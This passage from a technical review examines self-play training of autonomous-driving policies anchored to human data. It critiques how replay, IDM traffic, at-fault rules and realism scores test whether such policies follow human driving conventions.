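The earlier arithmetic suggests why such a small penalty could slow the cars down so much. At a discount factor of 0.99, waiting one more step lowers the return by at most 0.01 points. Hurrying is therefore only slightly better than waiting at each step, and the anchor can outweigh the difference and move the policy towards the human pace. These small losses add up over a whole trip, so a goal is worth 0.68 points after 38 steps but 0.53 after 64. A crash immediately subtracts a full point, which the anchor can hardly outweigh.

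Collisions also became less violent. Cornelisse and colleagues estimated how much each at-fault collision would change the car's velocity, a common indicator of injury risk. The largest change fell from 14.8 to 7.4 metres per second. The share of collisions above 15 miles per hour, where serious injury becomes much more likely, fell from 23.3% of 213 collisions (about 50) to 2.0% of 62 (about one). The exact shares may need correcting, though, because they imply an average change of at least 2.5 metres per second for the unanchored policy, but the reported average is 2.1.

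It is less certain whether the anchored policies collide less because they follow human conventions. In the researchers' videos, the policies keep larger gaps, avoid cutting in and give way at junctions. But the researchers did not count how often the car that should have gone first did so, and slower driving alone could prevent many collisions. A car that keeps to the recorded driver's path and pace will also avoid most replayed cars simply because the recorded driver avoided them.

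Cornelisse and colleagues also tested policies trained in 50,000 scenes on the 200 hardest scenes, those in which the recording car's path crossed the most other paths. Among replayed humans, the share of trips without any error rose from 90.8% for pure self-play to 93.1% with the 30-minute anchor. Among cars that follow the IDM, it barely changed, from 89.3% to 89.0%. If the anchor helped only by making the car slower and more careful, it would probably have helped with both kinds of traffic. The difference is small, but it fits the idea that the policy learns something specific to human drivers from the anchor.

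In these scenes, the at-fault collision rate was 4.9% for pure self-play and between 2.1% and 2.8% for policies with at least 30 minutes of human data. The imitation model trained on the full dataset had a similar rate of 2.7%, although Cornelisse and colleagues write that their policies keep the same lead over imitation here. The imitation model did much worse overall, completing only 43% of trips without an error. The researchers think that difficult encounters are too rare in nine-second scenes for self-play to learn them well. They suggest training more on scenes that the policy handles poorly, adding blind drivers as in Gigaflow, or sometimes letting the anchor drive one of the other cars.

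One could also skip self-play and train a single car directly among replayed human drivers. Policies trained this way had the lowest at-fault collision rates in replay tests, 0.2% to 0.3%. But when copies of them drove together, the rate rose to between 0.8% and 1.2%. They had trained only around cars that never react. Self-play gives a policy experience with other cars that respond to it, although people aren't driving them.

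### An anchor from the wrong city

Driving conventions vary by place, so an anchor may carry one city's habits into another. Wang and colleagues tested one such case by using self-play to adapt their Boston policy to Singapore. They started from a clone of Boston drivers and also used it as the anchor.

Self-play overrode the anchor where the Boston habit led to a crash or took the car off the road. With the additional training, the share of trips that failed because the car left the road fell from 36.0% to 0.9%, and the share that failed because of a collision fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. Most of the difficulty evidently came from the roads themselves, not from which side the car had to drive on. Mirroring the Singapore maps so that the Boston policy could keep right raised its success rate only from 42% to 44%.

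The anchor kept the driving human-like where the reward did not favor one behavior over another. Self-play in Singapore without a clone or an anchor reached 99% of its goals but had a realism score of only 0.65 to 0.70. A policy that started from the Boston clone and was anchored to it scored about 0.76. Increasing the weight of the penalty made the driving more realistic, but fewer cars reached their goals because the policy also kept Boston habits that did not suit Singapore's roads.

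The KL arithmetic also implies that when two unwritten rules earn nearly the same reward on a given road layout, the policy will follow the one in the Boston anchor. A policy could therefore learn to keep left in Singapore, because the map and the risk of a head-on crash require it, and still follow Boston's custom about who goes first in a narrow street. Wang and colleagues list local driving culture among the things their method has trouble capturing from a map. They also trained a policy with 3,200 recorded scenes from Singapore, and it did only slightly better in their tests. But those tests measured success and general realism with copies of the policy in every car, so a wrong custom shared by all the copies would cause no collisions.

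## How compatibility with human drivers is tested

The mistakes researchers can find when testing a driving policy depend on what controls the other cars. If copies of the policy drive every car, a wrong convention they share causes no trouble. Cars replayed from recorded traffic don't react to the tested car. Cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) do react, but they can't misunderstand the tested car as a person might.

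### Copies in the other cars

Testing a policy among copies of itself shows whether training has worked and whether the copies agree with each other. Cornelisse and colleagues use this test to check internal consistency, and they use other tests to judge compatibility with people.

Distelzweig and colleagues tested how self-play policies drive when the other cars are not copies of them. Their benchmark, BehaviorBench, includes 1,000 Waymo scenes chosen for features such as crossing paths, dense traffic and near-collisions. They trained one policy by self-play with a simple reward and another with extra terms for comfort and lane-keeping, each for 100 billion steps. The policy with the simple reward had almost no at-fault collisions among self-play cars at any stage of training. Among IDM cars, its at-fault collision rate was about ten times as high and did not steadily improve with more training.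 The gap was even larger for the policy with the extra reward terms.

Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that the policies overfit to their training partners. Their overall scores support this less clearly. A trip scores zero if the tested car causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal, and otherwise gets up to 100 for comfort and lane-keeping. The averages were:

| Tested driver | Among self-play cars | Among IDM cars | Among replayed humans |
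|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy, simple reward | 59.5 | 45.1 | 37.1 |
| PDM, a rule-based planner | 29.2 | 24.1 | 20.7 |
| SMART, an imitation model | 33.8 | 28.1 | 38.3 |

When IDM cars replaced the self-play cars, the self-play policy's score fell by 24%. PDM's score also fell, by 18%, even though PDM has no training partners to overfit to. Much of the self-play policy's drop therefore seems to come from IDM traffic being harder for any planner in these scenes. The tenfold difference in collisions is better evidence of overfitting, though the harder traffic may also explain some of it.

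### Arriving two seconds early

Human replay uses real human behaviour, but the recorded drivers were responding to a different car. Suppose that in a recording, a car pulls out of a side road at second 5 and clears the crossing by second 6.5, before a driver on the main road reaches it at second 7. The tested policy takes the main-road driver's place, drives slightly faster but within the speed limit, and reaches the crossing at second 5, just as the replayed car pulls out.

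A person on the side road would have seen the policy's car coming and waited, but the recorded car pulls out because it can only repeat its old trajectory. If the policy can't brake in time, the test counts a collision, even though the policy had priority and its approach was reasonable.

The opposite error is also possible. Suppose the recorded driver was on the side road and waited until second 7, after a main-road car had passed at second 6.5. The policy arrives at second 5, doesn't wait, and clears the crossing at second 6. A person on the main road might have braked hard or sounded the horn, but the recorded car keeps its speed and passes half a second behind the policy's car. The test records a trip without a collision, faster than the human's, although the policy failed to give way.

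Replaying recorded traffic can't reveal a standoff in which two drivers wait for each other, because the recorded cars move off at their recorded times whatever the policy does. A policy that waits for everyone can proceed once they have gone.

Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) write in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* that replaying recorded cars makes real drivers seem much more aggressive than they are, because the replayed cars never deviate from their recorded movements. This penalises a policy most when its timing differs from the recorded driver's. The pure self-play policy that Cornelisse and colleagues tested was on average 13 metres ahead of or behind the recorded driver along the route, so it often met other cars whose movements no longer fitted the situation.

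### Who is at fault

At-fault rules are meant to exclude collisions that the tested car could not reasonably have prevented. Cornelisse and colleagues take theirs from NAVSIM, a benchmark for driving from camera images. A collision is the tested car's fault if the other vehicle is in front of it at impact and the tested car is moving towards that vehicle. BehaviorBench adapts a more detailed rule from nuPlan:

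| Type of contact | Is the tested car at fault? |
|---|---|
| The tested car is standing still (below 0.1 m/s) | No |
| It drives into a stationary vehicle | Yes |
| It closes in on a vehicle ahead | Yes |
| Another vehicle hits it from behind | Only if it is changing lanes |
| The vehicles touch side-on | Only if it is changing lanes |
| It touches a pedestrian or cyclist | Always |

These rules work well when a car stops at a red light and a replayed car hits it from behind, but less well at the crossing. If the policy's car is on the main road and hits the side of the car that pulled out, the policy is at fault under both rules, even though it had priority. If the policy's car had arrived half a second earlier, the other car would have hit its side, and the policy would not be at fault.

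If the policy drives straight across from a side road without giving way and a main-road car hits its side, it is not at fault under either rule. Both rules are based on the vehicles' positions and movements at impact, not on who had priority. BehaviorBench's rule for pedestrians can instead assign fault to the policy unfairly. The pedestrians in its scenes replay recordings, so one could walk into the side of a car that was trying to avoid them, and the car would still be at fault.

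Counting only at-fault collisions can change which policy looks safer. In 10,000 scenes with replayed traffic, the pure self-play policy of Cornelisse and colleagues had fewer collisions than SMART trained on the full Waymo dataset (2.7% against 4.4%), but more at-fault collisions (2.1% against 1.6%). The fault rule excluded about a fifth of the self-play policy's collisions and almost two thirds of SMART's.

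Slow driving may explain part of this, because a car that falls behind the recorded driver's position is more likely to be hit from behind. The policy anchored to ten minutes of human data fits this explanation. Its collision rate was higher than that of pure self-play, at 3.9%, but its at-fault rate was lower, at 1.4%, so the rate of excused collisions rose from 0.6% to 2.5%. Excusing these collisions is reasonable because real drivers would have braked for many of the slower cars, but the same rule also excuses a policy that gets hit after braking for no reason.

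### Traffic that can't misread a signal

The tested car may creep forward to claim the right to go, or brake early to offer a gap. The IDM's formula has no term for such signals, so these movements affect the IDM car only if they change the gap in front of it.

Tests with IDM traffic therefore can't distinguish between the two rules at the unmarked crossing. The IDM car treats both directions alike, so a policy that follows the left rule should get the same average score as one that follows the right rule, even though one of them would keep colliding with human drivers in any given town.

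Testing in IDM traffic may even favour a pushy policy. Once the tested car has forced its way into the lane, the IDM car behind it brakes, and IDM does not model any expectation of going first. Montali and colleagues call such rule-based drivers "overly accommodating" and criticise replay for the opposite fault.

Sisask and colleagues reviewed 56 failures in Waymax, which give an idea of what such a test catches. In 32% of them, the tested car drove too close to the road's edge or clipped it while turning away, and in 20%, another vehicle appeared in front of or inside the car. In 14%, the car hit a vehicle that had braked in front of it, or hit one while approaching from the side. It left too little room when passing in 13%, and entered another vehicle's lane and was hit in 11%. These failures are useful for assessing control and caution, but few look like disagreements about who goes first.

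A planner can also do well in IDM traffic without negotiating. PDM assumes that every other vehicle will keep its current speed and direction. It uses the IDM to generate 15 trajectories with varying target speeds, and follows the one that scores best. It can't change lanes, yet it scored 92.1 on nuPlan's Val14 scenes, less than two points behind Gigaflow. Distelzweig and colleagues' self-play policy scored 67.2 there, partly because its driving was uncomfortable.

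In the more interactive Waymo scenes, the self-play policy scored 45.1 and PDM 24.1, reversing the earlier order even though the other cars still followed the IDM. Harder scenes therefore make IDM tests more informative about merging and getting past obstacles, but the tests still can't show whether a human driver would have understood what the car was doing.

### How the realism score works

Researchers also measure how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic. The most common measure comes from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. The simulator receives about one second of recorded traffic and continues the scene for eight seconds, with up to 128 road users. It does this 32 times for each scene, because the same situation can develop in several realistic ways.

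The original measure compares nine features, which *UniMM* (2025) lists in three groups:

- **Movement:** speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration.
- **Interaction:** distance to the nearest object, collisions and time to collision.
- **Map:** distance to the road's edge and driving off the road.

For each road user and feature, the simulated values form a histogram. As *SceneDiffuser* (2024) explains, this histogram combines all the time steps and all 32 continuations. With ten steps per second, it contains 32 × 80 = 2,560 values. The measure then looks up the probability p that the histogram gives to the recorded value f at each time step t. The score for one feature is

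exp[(1/T) Σ log p(fₜ)],

where T is the number of time steps. If every recorded speed falls in a part of the histogram that contains 20% of the simulated speeds, the score is 0.2. The final score averages over road users and scenes, and weights the features.

Combining the time steps loses the order of events. Suppose a human waits at a junction for four seconds and then drives at 10 metres per second for four seconds. A policy that does the same things in the opposite order has the same speed histogram. The speed score therefore does not show whether a car went first or waited, which is what a convention determines. The distance to other cars may show the difference.

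Rare collisions also have little effect on the overall score. If a road user doesn't collide in the recording, the score for the collision feature is roughly the share of simulated continuations in which it doesn't collide either. Doubling the collision rate from 1% to 2% therefore lowers the feature's score only from 0.99 to 0.98, and the feature is one of nine in the overall score.

A policy can be more realistic but less safe. SMART, trained on the full dataset, had a realism score of 0.755, compared with 0.725 for self-play anchored to 30 minutes of human data and 0.680 for pure self-play. But SMART collided more often than either of them, both among replayed human drivers and among copies of itself. A policy that leaves larger gaps than people do may instead be safer but less realistic.

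In Distelzweig and colleagues' interactive scenes, the recordings themselves scored 0.80, so even perfect imitation would not score 1. Random driving scored 0.41. SMART scored 0.74, and the IDM scored 0.67, above the self-play policy with the simple reward, which scored 0.64. The IDM can score this well without modeling other drivers' behavior because much of ordinary driving consists of following a lane and keeping a gap.

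Cornelisse's *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* defines human-likeness as "blending in", or behaving in a way that is statistically consistent with human drivers. The assumption is that policies that blend in are more likely to coordinate with people on real roads. This seems plausible for speed and following distance. It is less certain for the rare encounters in which a convention decides who goes first, because an average over all traffic can hide these encounters.

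Realism scores also depend on the version of the measure. *Multiverse Transformer* (2023), which won the 2023 challenge, scored 0.517. IDM, a simple car-following formula, scored 0.67 on the 2024 version, but the measure and the scenes were different, so the higher score doesn't show that IDM is more realistic. Waymo improved the calculation of collisions and off-road driving after the first challenge, according to its *Sim Agents (v0)*. In March 2024 it also smoothed the estimates of speed and acceleration, according to its *Sim Agents*. In 2025, it added traffic-light violations and changed which vehicles count towards the time-to-collision feature. SHRED's score of 0.631 and SPACER's of 0.741 can therefore show which is more realistic only if both come from the same version and the same scenes.

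### Does self-play help, or do the tests miss it?

In September 2026, the carmaker Xiaomi published a direct comparison between self-play and ordinary single-car training in *DriveZero*. In the ordinary version, the policy controlled one car in traffic that was half replayed and half IDM, with occasional emergency braking by the vehicle ahead. In the self-play version, it also controlled up to ten other vehicles, while the rest followed the IDM or recordings. The Xiaomi team reports these scores for the ordinary version and the best of four self-play variants:

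| nuPlan test | Other vehicles | Single-car training | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Val14 | Replay | 95.16 | 95.09 |
| Val14 | IDM | 94.25 | 93.92 |
| Test14-hard | Replay | 89.97 | 90.04 |
| Test14-hard | IDM | 89.18 | 88.96 |
| Test14-random | Replay | 94.50 | 95.04 |
| Test14-random | IDM | 95.00 | 95.63 |
| Average | | 93.01 | 93.11 |

One self-play variant scored higher than single-car training in three tests and lower in three. The other three variants averaged between 92.2 and 92.4, slightly below single-car training. This comparison shows no consistent benefit from self-play.

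The experiment did not isolate the effect of self-play, though. The self-play version ran a quarter as many simulated worlds at once for twice as many updates, so its main car got half as much driving time. But it could learn from up to 11 cars in each world. The best self-play variant also trained without the emergency braking. The table shows each run's best checkpoint, which makes a difference of a tenth of a point even less meaningful.

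The Xiaomi team blames the benchmark, whose IDM cars do not reward more natural interaction. The same argument applies to the replay tests. Single-car training also had an advantage because it used the same two kinds of traffic as the tests. If self-play mainly teaches a policy to deal with drivers who respond to it, that benefit would be hard to detect in these six tests.

The nuPlan benchmark doesn't penalize running red lights, so a policy can score worse when it learns to obey them. In another *DriveZero* experiment, which used a separate, smaller training setup, the researchers added a reward for obeying red lights. In scenes where the recorded human had obeyed the lights, the policy's violation rate fell from 3.88% to 2.03%, but all six nuPlan scores also fell, by 1.2 to 3.1 points. A score that doesn't reward obeying traffic lights is unlikely to reward subtler agreements between drivers.

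This makes the Xiaomi team's explanation plausible, but it doesn't show that self-play has a hidden benefit. The result would fit equally well if self-play adds little once a policy has trained with enough varied traffic. A fairer test would place both policies among drivers that respond to the tested car and that neither policy had trained with, such as SMART in BehaviorBench's interactive scenes. If the policies still scored the same, the benchmark would be a much less convincing explanation for their equal scores.

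Scoring higher than human drivers on such a benchmark doesn't show that a planner is compatible with them either. On NAVSIM, DriveZero's best camera-based planner scored 95.3 and the recorded human drivers scored 94.8. The humans did better at avoiding at-fault collisions (100 against 99.2), but the planner scored higher overall because it made more progress (92.5 against 87.5). *DriveZero* includes examples in which the human hesitated or remained stopped although the road ahead was clear. Some of those drivers may have been too cautious, but others may have been letting someone go first, and both behaviors lower the progress score.

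### Tests with people

The studies of Hanabi, Overcooked and Diplomacy described earlier all included human players, but there is much less evidence from live people for driving. Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear how far results with replayed and IDM traffic carry over to real roads. Sisask and colleagues have not yet tested their policy on the road in Tartu. They consider its collision and off-road rates too high, and it has trained only with perfect information about its surroundings, whereas a real car's sensors make errors and can't see through walls.

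Xiaomi reports in *DriveZero* that it tested a policy trained with self-play in real traffic on a small fleet of vehicles. The company chose self-play because simulated cars that follow rules or replay recorded driving don't respond as real drivers do. It trained the policy on scenes from its own driving logs and included recorded errors from the cars' perception software. On the road, separate software detected other vehicles and mapped the lanes, while the policy controlled the car. Xiaomi also published a video of a drive on a crowded city street.

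This is a company's account of its own system, and it gives no figures for distance, collisions or safety-driver interventions. It shows that such a policy can control a real car among people for at least one drive. But it does not compare the policy with one trained without self-play, so we can't tell whether self-play made a difference. We also don't know how often other drivers had to brake or swerve because the car surprised them.

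Measuring a policy's crash rate would take a lot of driving. If a car drives n miles without a crash, its crash rate is below about 3/n per mile with 95% confidence. Vinitsky estimates that people crash once every 20,000 to 100,000 miles. To show that a policy crashes no more often than that, a company would need to drive it 60,000 to 300,000 miles without a crash, and farther if any crash occurred.

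Researchers could test conventions much faster. The Tartu team's 63 staged encounters were enough to measure how often the main-road car gave way, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Researchers could repeat these encounters in a driving simulator with a person in one of the cars, and record who went first, how hard each driver braked and whether the cars got stuck. It would be better to recruit many people and give each only a few encounters, because people learn a partner's habits with practice, as the Overcooked players did.
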